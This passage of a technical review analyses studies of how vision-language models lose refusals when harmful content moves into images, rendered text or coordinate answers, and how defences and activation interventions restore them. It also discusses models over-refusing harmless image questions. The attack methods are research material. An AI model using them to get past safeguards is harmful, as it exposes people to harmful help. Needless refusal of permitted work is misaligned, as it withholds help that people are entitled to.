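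The high agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, the judges received the typed request and only the text part of the image version. If the harmful subject is in the picture, a judge that sees only the text cannot confirm that it is there. The instructions also list irrelevant images as a reason to reject a pair, so the judges may have seen the images. If they did not, the high agreement probably reflects lenient judging. The judges were also the two commercial models under test.

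For the second check, GPT-5.4-mini compared each answer the open models gave to an image version with the original typed request, and classed it as fully addressing the request, partly addressing it or going off topic. Between 83% and 98% of each model's answers addressed the request at least in part. These percentages are consistent with samples of 118 answers for LLaVA-1.5, 86 for Qwen2.5-VL, 84 for Llama 3.2 Vision and possibly as few as 16 for LLaVA-NeXT, but not with the full number of unrefused requests.

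The second check is more convincing, because an answer that fits the original request is good evidence that the model understood the image. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lost refusals. LLaVA-NeXT is a partial exception, since only 25% of its answers fully addressed the request, compared with 70% to 80% for the other three models.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that the safety mechanism failed while perception worked. They say that a model whose answer addresses the request has recognised the intent. But the check shows only that the model could read the image, not whether it recognised the harm. Their separate analysis of the models' activations addresses that question more directly.

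Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, point out that moving the harm into an image also means rewriting the text. A direct request becomes an indirect one that refers to something in the picture, so the model may answer because of the new wording rather than the image. They add that a picture can show a bomb or violence fairly clearly, but fraud or a breach of privacy is much harder to depict, so part of the original meaning may be lost.

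A good control would keep the indirect wording and type out whatever the image had contained. Refusals would stay low if the wording caused the drop and recover if the image did. The refusal rates in the paired test don't come from such a control, so the drops combine the effects of the image and the rewriting.

### Varying text and image independently

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* includes a behavioural test called VISAFE-EVAL. It combines each of 472 harmful intents with three kinds of typed query and eight image conditions, for about 11,300 requests per model.

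The typed query is the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question that asks for the steps of the activity in the picture. The image conditions are no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request rendered as text in three styles. Image generators produced the harmful scenes, either for MM-SafetyBench or for this test, though the scenes are sometimes called natural images to distinguish them from rendered text. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

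The table below gives four of the 24 combinations. The last two columns come closest to moving the harm out of the text.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
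| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

*Refusal rates in per cent, from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?**

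When the typed request was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time in all eight image conditions. Their lowest rate was 94.5%, for Gemma-4-31B with no image, so adding an image did not stop these models from refusing.

The paper names two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful scene accompanied the request. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to answering, it referred to the image before answering. A harmless photograph left its refusal rate almost unchanged at 90.9%, while a blank image lowered it to 85.2%. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-2B refused least often with no image (85.6%), and its rate rose to between 88.1% and 99.3% with an image of any kind.

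The full results contain further exceptions. GLM-4.1V-9B's refusal rate fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when the image showed a harmful scene. InternVL3.5-8B's rate barely changed with the scene but fell from 92.3% to between 81.0% and 84.5% when the image showed the same request as rendered text. The model then receives the harmful request twice, typed and as an image, yet refuses less often. It probably still recognises the harm, since the typed words are unchanged. Either the image made recognising the harm less likely to lead to a refusal, or it strengthened the model's tendency to answer.

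### When only the image is harmful

Refusal rates differed much more between models with the neutral question. They ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B when the image showed a harmful scene, and from 61.7% to 100% when it showed rendered text. Every model refused rendered text more often than the scene. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, refused 89.2% of the requests with rendered text and 57.8% of those with a scene.

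The paper's explanation is that models refuse more often when they can extract more harmful text from the image. This fits the pattern, but so could another difference: rendered text states the harmful request in full, whereas a scene only suggests it. Someone sitting at a computer could be breaking into a system or doing their job, and a model that describes the job has done nothing wrong. The judge, GPT-4o, was given the typed question and the answer but not the picture, and it had to label each answer as either refusal or compliance, with no category for a harmless interpretation of the scene. GLM-4.1V-9B's 10.4% refusal rate therefore does not mean that it gave harmful help in the other 89.6% of cases.

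High refusal rates under the neutral question are also hard to interpret, because the reported results cover harmful scenes and rendered text but not harmless photographs with the same question. Some or all of Qwen3.5-9B's 93.4% refusal rate could come from a general tendency to refuse this question about any picture, rather than from the harmful content.

Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant, which writes out reasoning before it answers, refused almost equally often when a harmful typed request came with a harmful scene, at 98.1% and 97.5%. Both refused 17.5% of the time when a harmless question came with a harmful scene. But with the neutral question, the ordinary model refused 93.4% of harmful scenes and the thinking variant only 50.8%. The gap was much smaller for rendered text, where the ordinary model refused 100% and the thinking variant 93.9%.

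The thinking variant still refused when the harm was in words, but it stopped refusing many requests when it had to infer the harm from a scene. It may have reasoned its way to a harmless interpretation, or reasoning about the task may have made it more likely to complete it. The token limit could also have affected the measurement. The settings listed for finding safety neurons limited outputs to 512 tokens, and if the same limit applied here, long reasoning may have been cut off before the model reached a refusal. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it cannot show that reasoning weakens refusals in general.

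The way a model combines text and images also does not predict how often it refuses harmful scenes. Developers describe four of the ten models as natively multimodal: Gemma-4-31B, GLM-4.1V-9B and the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. These four include the models with the highest and lowest refusal rates, and the other six have rates between 55.4% and 89.2%.

### A harmful picture with a harmless question

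When a harmful scene was paired with a harmless, unrelated typed question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* treats this as a sign that the safety mechanism depends on the text and very little on the image. However, even a model that recognised every harmful picture should answer a harmless question if the answer does not contribute to the harm, so answering is not in itself a safety failure. The paper itself counts refusals in this setting as over-refusal.

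Harm in the picture does not seem to cause many of these refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused harmless questions 18.6% of the time with a harmful scene and 18.4% with a harmless photograph. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the harmless photograph (19.2%) than with the harmful scene (17.4%). Both models may have refused because the image had nothing to do with the question. Qwen3-VL-32B responded more clearly to the image's content, refusing 24.8% of the time with harmful scenes and 8.8% with harmless photographs.

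Rendered text raised over-refusal more than harmful scenes did on most models, and over-refusal reached 54.5% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, refused only 10.6% of harmless questions that came with a harmful request as rendered text, about the same as with random noise. Yet it refused all the rendered requests under the neutral question, which asks about the picture's contents. It could evidently read the words, but refused them only when the typed question made them part of the task. That is closer to how a model should behave than refusing whenever harmful words appear.

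### Blank images and images that match the request

Wei and colleagues report that adding a blank image to harmful text raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's jailbreak success rate by 28.13% on HADES, a 2024 set of harmful requests with matching images. They probably mean percentage points, since they also use a per cent sign for other differences in points. Even an image with no content made this model refuse substantially less often.

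LLaVA-1.5 is from 2023, and newer models do not consistently show the effect. In VISAFE-EVAL, a blank image changed the refusal rate for harmful text by −7.4 to +10.0 points, and by less than 2 points on six of the ten models. *The Uncontrolled Variable*, discussed earlier, found that a blank image made three of four commercially hosted models more cautious. The 28-point result is good evidence about an early model with weak safety training, but it does not establish a general property of vision-language models.

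An image's content can also matter when the text is already harmful. Wei and colleagues covered HADES images with decreasing amounts of noise and found that LLaVA-1.5 gave more harmful answers as the images became clearer. They also compared five generated images for each request, keeping the typed words the same, and found that images that matched the request more closely led to more harmful answers.

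The model complied more when the harmful picture was clearer, the opposite of what we would expect if it were adding up evidence of harm from the text and image. A relevant picture may strengthen the model's tendency to answer, perhaps because images in visual instruction tuning usually match the text. It may also weaken the effect of recognised harm on the model's response. Wei and colleagues favour the second explanation and note that a substantial share of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. But they found these warnings by searching for keywords, which would also pick up stock phrases.

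### Turning the image back into text

ECSO, a defence that Gou and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to restore refusals by converting images to text. The model first answers the request and then checks its answer for harm. If it finds any, it describes the image in writing and answers again using the description in place of the image. Later papers have tested ECSO against other defences, with mixed results.

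Wei and colleagues tested ECSO with harmful typed requests and related images. With generated pictures, ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 77.3% to 30.0% on HADES and from 80.6% to 17.0% on MM-SafetyBench. For InternVL-Chat-19B, the rate fell from 38.9% to 19.4% on HADES and from 71.7% to 25.1% on MM-SafetyBench. The typed text was openly harmful throughout, so the harm was clear without the image description. Removing the image may have lowered the rates, which would fit the blank-image result on LLaVA-1.5. The self-check is another possible cause, because the model gets a second attempt only after judging its first answer harmful.

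The tests by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant to harm moved out of the text, because the harmful content was in the image. For FigStep's rendered text, ECSO raised refusals on all four open models. The percentages imply a set of only 22 prompts. Refusals rose from 1 to 10 for LLaVA-1.5, from 0 to 13 for LLaVA-NeXT, from 5 to 17 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 1 to 15 for Llama 3.2 Vision. These gains are large even for such a small set. All four models refused many of these requests after ECSO converted the images to text, so they were still able to refuse the subject matter.

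On MM-SafetyBench, however, refusals rose only on Qwen2.5-VL, from 36.5% to 51.2%. They fell by 6 to 10 points on the other three models. The description step may explain these falls. Zhang and colleagues asked for a description of objects, scenes, colours and actions, without subjective judgements. Such a description may omit what made the request harmful, whereas the important content of a FigStep image is a sentence that the model can copy out.

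Llama Guard, a separate classifier, labelled 86.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's MM-SafetyBench answers harmless without a defence but only 53.6% with ECSO, even though refusals had gone up. More refusals would normally mean more harmless answers, so one of the two measures, or the way the defence was set up, may be unreliable. The FigStep result supports the claim that converting images to text can restore refusals, but the MM-SafetyBench result suggests that this works only if the text still conveys the harmful content.

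### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparison uses the same cells of VISAFE-EVAL as the paired test. Adding an image to the harmful text tests whether the image interferes with a refusal that the text should already trigger. Replacing the harmful text with a neutral question and a harmful image tests whether the model can refuse based on the image. On average, the ten models refused 92.6% of the time when given the typed request alone, 65.3% when given the neutral question with a harmful scene, and 87.5% when given the neutral question with rendered text.

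Moving the harm into a scene therefore lowered the refusal rate by about 27 points, close to the 32 that Zhang and colleagues found on their open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both studies, and its refusal rate fell by 32 points in the paired test and by 29 in VISAFE-EVAL when the harm moved from typed text to a scene. VISAFE-EVAL also shows that an image usually reduces refusals only slightly if the harmful text stays, so a benchmark whose typed text reveals the risk will make a model look safer with images than it is.

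The choice of requests accounts for some of the remaining difference. VISAFE-EVAL began with 1,873 harmful intents and kept 992 after a quality check. It then kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This ensures that there are text refusals an image could reverse, but it removes the borderline requests, where an image is most likely to change whether a model refuses.

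In the logistic model from the earlier worked example, the same change in $s-h$, the balance between the safety signal and the pull to answer, affects borderline requests much more than firmly refused ones. Suppose an image lowers $s-h$ by 1. For a request that the model refuses very firmly, with $s-h=4$, the refusal probability falls 3 points, from 0.98 to 0.95. For a borderline request with $s-h=0.5$, it falls 24 points, from 0.62 to 0.38. The steady rates above 90% therefore show that images seldom overturn firm refusals, but they don't rule out an effect on less certain ones.

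The paired test shows that the models understood the requests well enough to answer. This leaves two of the three versions of mismatched generalisation, in which the models either fail to recognise the harm or recognise it but do not refuse. The test's refusal rates alone cannot distinguish between them. For the stronger models, VISAFE-EVAL favours unrecognised harm. These models refuse reliably with an image present, so images do not generally break the link between harm and refusal. They also refuse rendered text nearly as often as typed text. Their refusals fall mainly when they have to infer the harm from a scene, where recognition is hardest.

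The evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing comes from cases where the harmful text is still typed in the prompt, but refusals drop when an image is added. This happens when LLaVA-1.5 is given a blank image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B a harmful scene, and InternVL3.5-8B an image of the request's text. Competing objectives would explain these cases equally well if an image strengthens the model's tendency to answer.

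Neither kind of test can show whether safety examples were missing, because the researchers did not control the models' safety data. The high refusal rates for rendered text could mean that safety training on typed text carried over to words in images, or that developers added rendered text to their safety data after FigStep made the weakness widely known.

Models do not reliably refuse harmful requests rendered as images either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 78.8% of rendered requests in VISAFE-EVAL but only 5 of the 22 FigStep prompts, about 23%. The FigStep set is small, and the requests and judges differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both tests required the model to read a harmful request from an image, but they also differed in what the typed text asked it to do with the words. If that difference caused even part of the gap, a model's refusals depend on the task as well as on whether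 the harmful request appears as text or as an image.

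## Refusal when the task changes and the harmful content does not

If competing objectives cause a failure to refuse, a model should refuse the same harmful content less often when the request puts more pressure on it to answer. The comparisons so far mostly changed where the harmful content appeared or whether an image came with it. A test of competing objectives should keep the harmful content the same and change only the task. Few studies do this with harmful image requests, and the closest one lacks the kind of neutral control that supported this explanation for text.

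### Requirements of a clean test

To test whether safety and helpfulness compete, the image, the harmful content and the harm done by complying must stay the same while the task changes. VISAFE-EVAL's harmful and harmless questions about the same scene differ in the harm done by complying, so the difference in refusals between them can't show whether the two objectives compete.

A clean test also needs a neutral control, like the plain greeting and the inverted instructions that Alexander Wei and colleagues used on text. The control prompt includes the same kind of instruction, except that it doesn't encourage the model to answer. Without this control, a change in refusals could simply be due to the extra instruction making the prompt longer or stranger.

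The hardest requirement to meet is that safety training covers both tasks equally well. If refusals fall after the answer format changes, the new format may have made the model more likely to comply, or safety training may never have included that format. Alexander Wei and colleagues classify limits on writing style as examples of competing objectives, because a formal refusal would break those limits, but they classify unusual output formats as examples of mismatched generalisation.

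### Answering in words or in coordinates

The grounding study by Shayegani and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the task, because it changes only the required form of the answer. Its 15,401 matched pairs cover direct harm, social stereotypes and physical danger around robots.

All five models refused less often when they had to give coordinates, in all three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most overall, but its refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 74.1% on direct harm and from 86.0% to 39.6% on physical danger. Poor skill at locating things is unlikely to explain the gap, because the judge counted an empty answer, or a mark on something clearly irrelevant, as a refusal. Such errors would have inflated the refusal rate for coordinates.

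A model can object more easily in words than with a box on the picture. In one stereotype example, the model answered in words that the image contained no evidence for the claim, which counted as a refusal, but a box cannot convey such a reply. Shayegani and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and the other also gave it dummy coordinates to use as a refusal.

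Offering the dummy coordinates raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's refusals on direct harm from 20.9% to 35.4% but lowered its refusals on stereotypes from 36.2% to 23.6%. VisionReasoner-7B's refusals stayed below 5% under every prompt. The lack of a way to refuse may therefore explain part of the gap for some models, but not all of it.

A better neutral control would ask the model to name the same place in words, such as the left side of the room. This would remove the coordinate format but keep the information and the harm. If refusals stayed low, the request for a location would be responsible; if they rose again, the coordinate format would be. An effect of the format would still fit both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

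Harmless requests are of little use here for measuring the pull towards answering. Before any further training, the two models that Shayegani and colleagues examined most closely refused at most 2.3% of the matched harmless controls in either format, so a stronger pull could hardly lower the refusal rate further.

### Warnings inside harmful answers

A model sometimes gives harmful help and warns that the act is illegal. Zhihua Wei and colleagues treat such warnings as evidence that the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse. They searched the harmful answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B for about 20 words and phrases, and counted an answer as containing a warning if it included any of them. They left out explicit refusals such as apologies.

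The requests came from HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K (2,000 harmful text requests paired with images). On all three sets, a substantial share of the harmful answers contained a listed phrase. This was also true for HADES and MM-SafetyBench when the typed words were harmless and the harmful content was in the image.

If these phrases are real warnings, they suggest that the model noticed the harm, since a model that calls an act illegal has the relevant information somewhere. When it helps anyway, the pull to answer seems to have outweighed its safety training. But the model would behave the same way if recognising harm only weakly triggered refusal and the pull to answer were no stronger than usual. Zhihua Wei and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, based on the model's internal states.

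The phrase list makes the count unreliable. It includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which can appear in any set of instructions. In the one full answer they print, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. The search would flag that sentence as a safety warning, even though the sentence is part of the harmful help. The answer does end with a real warning about the law.

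Even a real warning may only repeat a pattern from training, since much of the training text about risky subjects probably ends with a disclaimer. A warning at the end could also be prompted by the harmful answer the model has just written, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the model had detected when it began to comply.

The published count covers only harmful answers, so it cannot rule out that the warnings are stock phrasing. Harmless questions on similar subjects would provide a baseline. If their answers contained the same phrases equally often, the warnings would be stock phrasing. Another test would compare requests that the model refuses as plain text with those it answers. If the warnings reflect recognised harm, they should be more common in the first group once an image is added.

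### Instructions that make a model withhold an answer

Gupta and Chakraborty studied the reverse case, in which caution stops a model from describing what it can see. They gave three models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an added instruction to be safe and cautious and to abstain if the image did not clearly supply the answer. They interpret their results as showing that safety training overrides vision, but they did not vary safety training.

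Given an instruction about uncertainty, Qwen3-VL-8B went from never abstaining to withholding an answer on 32% of questions in VQA-v2, a general set of questions about photographs. It withheld an answer on 56% of questions in POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. The model was following the instruction, sometimes too strictly, so these results do not show how safety training affects descriptions.

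Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still had the answers, and offer two kinds of evidence. For the first, they blurred each image and measured how much this lowered the score of the first word in the model's response. The score still depended on the image when the model abstained. But the first word was then usually part of the abstention, so the test shows that the image influenced whether the model abstained, not that the model had the answer.

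They then suppressed the activations associated with abstaining. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers rose by 18 percentage points and its wrong answers by 5, which supports their argument. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by about 30. Guessing on POPE's yes-or-no questions would give a similar split, so many of those abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. Phi-3-Vision's correct answers on POPE rose by 30 points, while its wrong answers fell by 4. The recovered answers show that some models still had the knowledge on some tasks.

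Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, varied instructions with better controls, but their refusals do not concern safety either. They gave three open models 900 harmless questions that the attached images could not answer. They kept each image and question fixed and added one of three instructions:

- to refuse if the image lacked the evidence;
- to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally;
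- to refuse if the question should not be answered, with no reason given.

The instruction about harm deliberately did not match the questions, none of which was harmful. It changed refusals by between −2.3 and +13.2 points, whereas the other two instructions raised them by 18.4 to 45.2 points. So the meaning of an instruction affected refusals much more than its presence alone.

The mismatched instruction still had a side effect on the smallest model, InternVL3-2B. When the instruction came before the question, the model refused 119 more times. Only 12 of these refusals were on safety grounds, while 67 were for missing evidence and 40 had no clear reason. An instruction that mentions refusing can apparently make some models refuse more often for reasons unrelated to safety, and researchers studying harmful requests could mistake this for better recognition of harm.

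Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it also changed refusals, lowering them by about 8 points on both InternVL models and raising them by 14.9 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A controlled test would therefore have to keep instructions in the same position or test both positions.

Suresh and colleagues also had a judge mark responses that combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. These made up 0.8% to 9.1% of the original models' responses, depending on the model and instruction, and up to 33.2% after further training to refuse. Such a label would measure half-refusals of harmful requests better than a list of phrases would. The study shows that instructions compete to influence a model's response, but it doesn't show that any of them overcomes safety training.

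### Context changed while the jailbreak stays fixed

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, but their seven models take only text. They prepared jailbreaks against each model in its default state, then reused them under system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as being open or conscientious, and were not meant to affect safety.

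The effects were large in both directions. One kind of attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) with the default Llama-2-7B and on 29 of 50 (58%) with the conscientious personality. With Llama-3.1-8B, another attack's success rate fell from 27 of 50 (54%) to a low of 1 of 50 (2%). These changes are too large to be due to chance, but picking the most extreme of five personalities tends to exaggerate the typical effect.

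Without a jailbreak, harmful requests had a 0% success rate under every system prompt, so the personalities changed the outcome only when a jailbreak was already pushing the model towards compliance. This fits competing objectives, since a small extra influence matters most when the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse. But Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not generalise evenly to different contexts, which is closer to mismatched generalisation. The direction of the effect also varied with the model and the attack, so no personality made compliance more likely by a fixed amount.

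Studies of image requests that use different system prompts may get different refusal rates for reasons unrelated to the images. It is unknown whether giving a model a personality would change how often it refuses ordinary harmful image requests with no jailbreak added.

### Refusing harmless image requests

Over-refusal matters here because a change in general caution can look like a change in the competition between objectives. If an instruction raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests equally, it has probably made the model more cautious overall. MOSSBench, a 2024 set of harmless image requests, is an early test for over-refusal. When Shayegani and colleagues ran it on newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% of the requests and VisionReasoner-7B refused 2.3%.

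VisionReasoner-7B refused only 41.0% of the directly harmful requests in words, compared with 78.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of its low over-refusal therefore probably comes from refusing less in general, and the lower figure does not show that it judges requests better.

Over-refusal also depends heavily on the test set, even for a single model.

| Harmless requests given to Qwen3-VL-8B | Refused |
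|---|---|
| Controls for the direct-harm set | 0.0 |
| Controls for the stereotype set | 1.3 |
| MOSSBench | 15.3 |
| Unrelated question, no image | 2.0 |
| Unrelated question, harmful scene | 25.4 |
| Unrelated question, harmful request as rendered text | 42.9 |

*Refusal rates in per cent. The first three rows are from Shayegani and colleagues and the others from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?**

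The studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 42.9%. The test sets also differ, since MOSSBench and the matched controls contain questions about the picture, while VISAFE-EVAL pairs a harmful picture with an unrelated question. A system prompt can change refusal rates as much as the choice of test set. The prompt that offered dummy coordinates raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the direct-harm controls, which are answered in words, from 0.0% to 43.7%. Much of that prompt's apparent safety gain may therefore be general caution.

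*DUAL-Bench* (2025) always uses a typed request to describe the image, and varies whether the instruction shown in the image is harmful. This isolates the effect of the words in the picture well, but a test of competing objectives needs to change the task and keep the harmful content fixed. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to describe a picture of a harmful request, since repeating the request is less harmful than fulfilling it.

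The method of counting refusals is another source of error. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) scores over-refusal on harmless questions from VLGuard, an image safety dataset, with a fixed list of phrases. The list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers, so the paper's over-refusal rates are upper limits. The same answer, if it includes cautious advice, could count as a refusal in this test and as a safety warning in another.

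### The missing experiment

| Study | What changed | Images | Harmful requests | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Answer in words or coordinates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | Instruction to be cautious | Yes | No | No |
| Suresh and colleagues | Meaning and position of an instruction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | System prompt | No | Yes, with jailbreaks | No |

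None of these studies isolates the effect of competing objectives in vision-language models. The grounding results show that the task affects refusal when the harm is fixed, but not why. They also lack a text-only comparison, because without an image there is nothing to mark.

The missing experiment would use a task that works in both media. Each harmful request would appear as text and as an image, once with an instruction that favours answering and once with a neutral instruction of similar length, form and position. Let $p$ be the probability of refusal and $L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. In the logistic model from the earlier worked example, $L=s-h$, the safety signal minus the pull to comply. The quantity of interest is

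$$D=(L_{\text{image, neutral}}-L_{\text{image, pull}})-(L_{\text{text, neutral}}-L_{\text{text, pull}})$$

If the instruction changes only the pull, $s$ cancels within each pair of brackets, and $D$ is the instruction's extra pull when the request is an image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction lowers the refusal rate from 0.95 to 0.88 in text and from 0.82 to 0.50 with an image. The log-odds fall by 0.95 in text and 1.52 with the image, so $D$ is about 0.6. Competing objectives would predict this if images strengthen the pull. A value near zero would mean that the instruction has about the same pull for text and images.

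$D$ would not detect a pull that every image creates under any instruction, because that pull would also cancel out. Adding a blank image to the text requests would help detect it, and matched harmless requests would show whether the model had just become more or less cautious in general. The experimenter would also need to measure how well the model recognises the harm under each instruction, since the calculation fails if the instruction changes $s$.

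Researchers could check coverage further by training an open model on equal numbers of refusals for both instructions in both media. They could then test it with two new, equally unfamiliar instructions, one neutral and one that encourages an answer more strongly. If only the second reduced refusals, and did so more for images than for text, a lack of safety examples would be a poor explanation of the difference.

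## What happens inside the model when an image is added

Refusal counts cannot show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the difference in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the decoder computes from the text and image. They can also change those numbers and see whether the answer changes. Studies from 2024 to 2026 have consistently found that an image can move the activations of a harmful request away from those that lead to a refusal, but their findings differ on whether the model still detects the harm.

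### Refusal directions, probes and interventions

The decoder passes each token's row of numbers through dozens of layers. These studies mostly examine the row for the last token of the prompt, because the model produces the first word of its answer from that row. Let $h^l(x)$ be this row at layer $l$ for prompt $x$.

To find a refusal direction, a researcher gives a model many harmful requests, sorts them by whether the model refused, and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other:

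$$r^l=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}h^l(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ans}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ans}}}h^l(x)$$

Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of refused requests and $D_{\text{ans}}$ the set of answered ones. The dot product of $h^l(x)$ and $r^l$ gives a request's position along the direction. A higher value means the request's activations are more like those of a refused request.

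If the researcher compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, the direction mixes harm with refusal, because the groups differ in both.

A probe can detect information about harm that the model does not use. It may also have learned some other difference between the groups, such as the style of the pictures. Researchers can instead intervene by changing the activations, for example by adding a multiple of $r^l$, and check how the model's answer changes. If adding $r^l$ makes the model refuse, and an equally large change in a random direction has no effect, then $r^l$ can influence refusal. But making the model refuse a harmless request in this way does not show that it now represents the request as harmful.

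### Whether images hide the harm

Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed an early correction called CMRM in 2024, and Zou, Kang and colleagues proposed another, ShiftDC, in 2025. Both start from the representation shift, the change in activations when an image is added or replaces text. According to Zhihua Wei and colleagues, CMRM compares the model's activations for a typed request with those for the same request plus a blank image, then subtracts the difference from the model's activations. It treats everything an image adds as something to remove, whatever the image shows.

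ShiftDC removes only part of the shift that an image causes inside the model. It first uses text alone to compute a direction from harmless to harmful requests, then removes the part of the shift that lies along this direction and keeps the rest. The reasoning is that adding an image makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one.

Zhihua Wei and colleagues object that the evidence for distorted perception came from requests reworded to move the harm into the image, a problem already noted in the paired refusal tests. They therefore kept the typed request openly harmful and compared activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. They used 3,000 harmless image-question pairs and 7,290 harmful pairs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench.

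Zhihua Wei and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The leading direction separated harmless from harmful requests, and the next separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes then sorted the requests into these three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. The harmful requests that the model answered formed a separate group, whereas they should have resembled harmless ones if images had hidden the harm. The researchers concluded that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

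The separation of harmful from harmless requests is less surprising than it sounds, because the harmful words were in the typed text, which the model could read whatever image came with it. The harmless pairs also came from a dataset that LLaVA's developers used for fine-tuning, while the harmful requests came with generated pictures, images of key words, or both. A probe could therefore have sorted the two groups by image style or by how familiar they were to the model. Harmless questions with the same kinds of images would make a better comparison.

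The split between refused and answered requests is also partly to be expected, because the probe reads the activations that produce the model's first word, and these should indicate whether it will refuse. The more useful result is that answered harmful requests did not group with the harmless ones. This is reasonable evidence that the model recognises harm when it is typed, but it provides little evidence about requests where the harm is only in the picture.

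### The shift as a projection

An image changes a model's activations in many ways that have nothing to do with safety. To isolate the relevant part, Zhihua Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction, which runs from the average refused request to the average request that the model answered harmfully. Both averages came from harmful text paired with images. Scaled to length one, the direction is

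$$d^l=\frac{\mu^l_{\text{jail}}-\mu^l_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert\mu^l_{\text{jail}}-\mu^l_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

They then ran each request with and without its image, keeping the text the same. The difference is the total shift, $\Delta h^l(x)$, and its projection onto the jailbreak direction is the part related to jailbreaks:

$$s^l(x)=\Delta h^l(x)^{\top}d^l$$

As an invented example, suppose activations had only two coordinates and a higher first coordinate meant a stronger tendency to refuse. A harmful request has activations $(4,1)$ as text and $(3,3)$ with an image, so the total shift is $(-1,2)$. The projection of this shift onto the jailbreak direction, $(-1,0)$, is 1. Dividing by the length of the total shift, about 2.24, gives a normalised value of 0.45, which is the cosine of the angle between the shift and the jailbreak direction.

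In the real models, the normalised value tended to be above 0.3 for requests that the model answered harmfully and below 0.1 for harmless ones. It also rose as images became clearer or matched the text more closely, and both changes made LLaVA-1.5 give more harmful answers.

JRS-Rem, the defence built on this measure, subtracts $s^l(x)d^l$ from the last token's activations whenever the normalised value exceeds 0.2. In the invented example, this moves the request from $(3,3)$ to $(4,3)$. The refusal coordinate returns to its value for text, and the rest of the image's effect remains.

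On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem lowered the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES and from 81.4% to 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Removing half the projection lowered the rates to 46.2% and 52.5%. An equally large change along a random direction had almost no effect. In the reverse test, Zhihua Wei and colleagues took harmful requests that the model had refused and pushed their activations along the jailbreak direction. The model then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them harmfully, depending on the strength of the push, compared with at most 1.6% when the push was along the random direction.

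These are strong results about what controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5, but they do not show why adding an image moves a request towards the answered group. The direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so moving a request along it should change whether the model refuses or answers. The image might weaken the safety signal or strengthen the model's tendency to answer, and either would move the request the same way.

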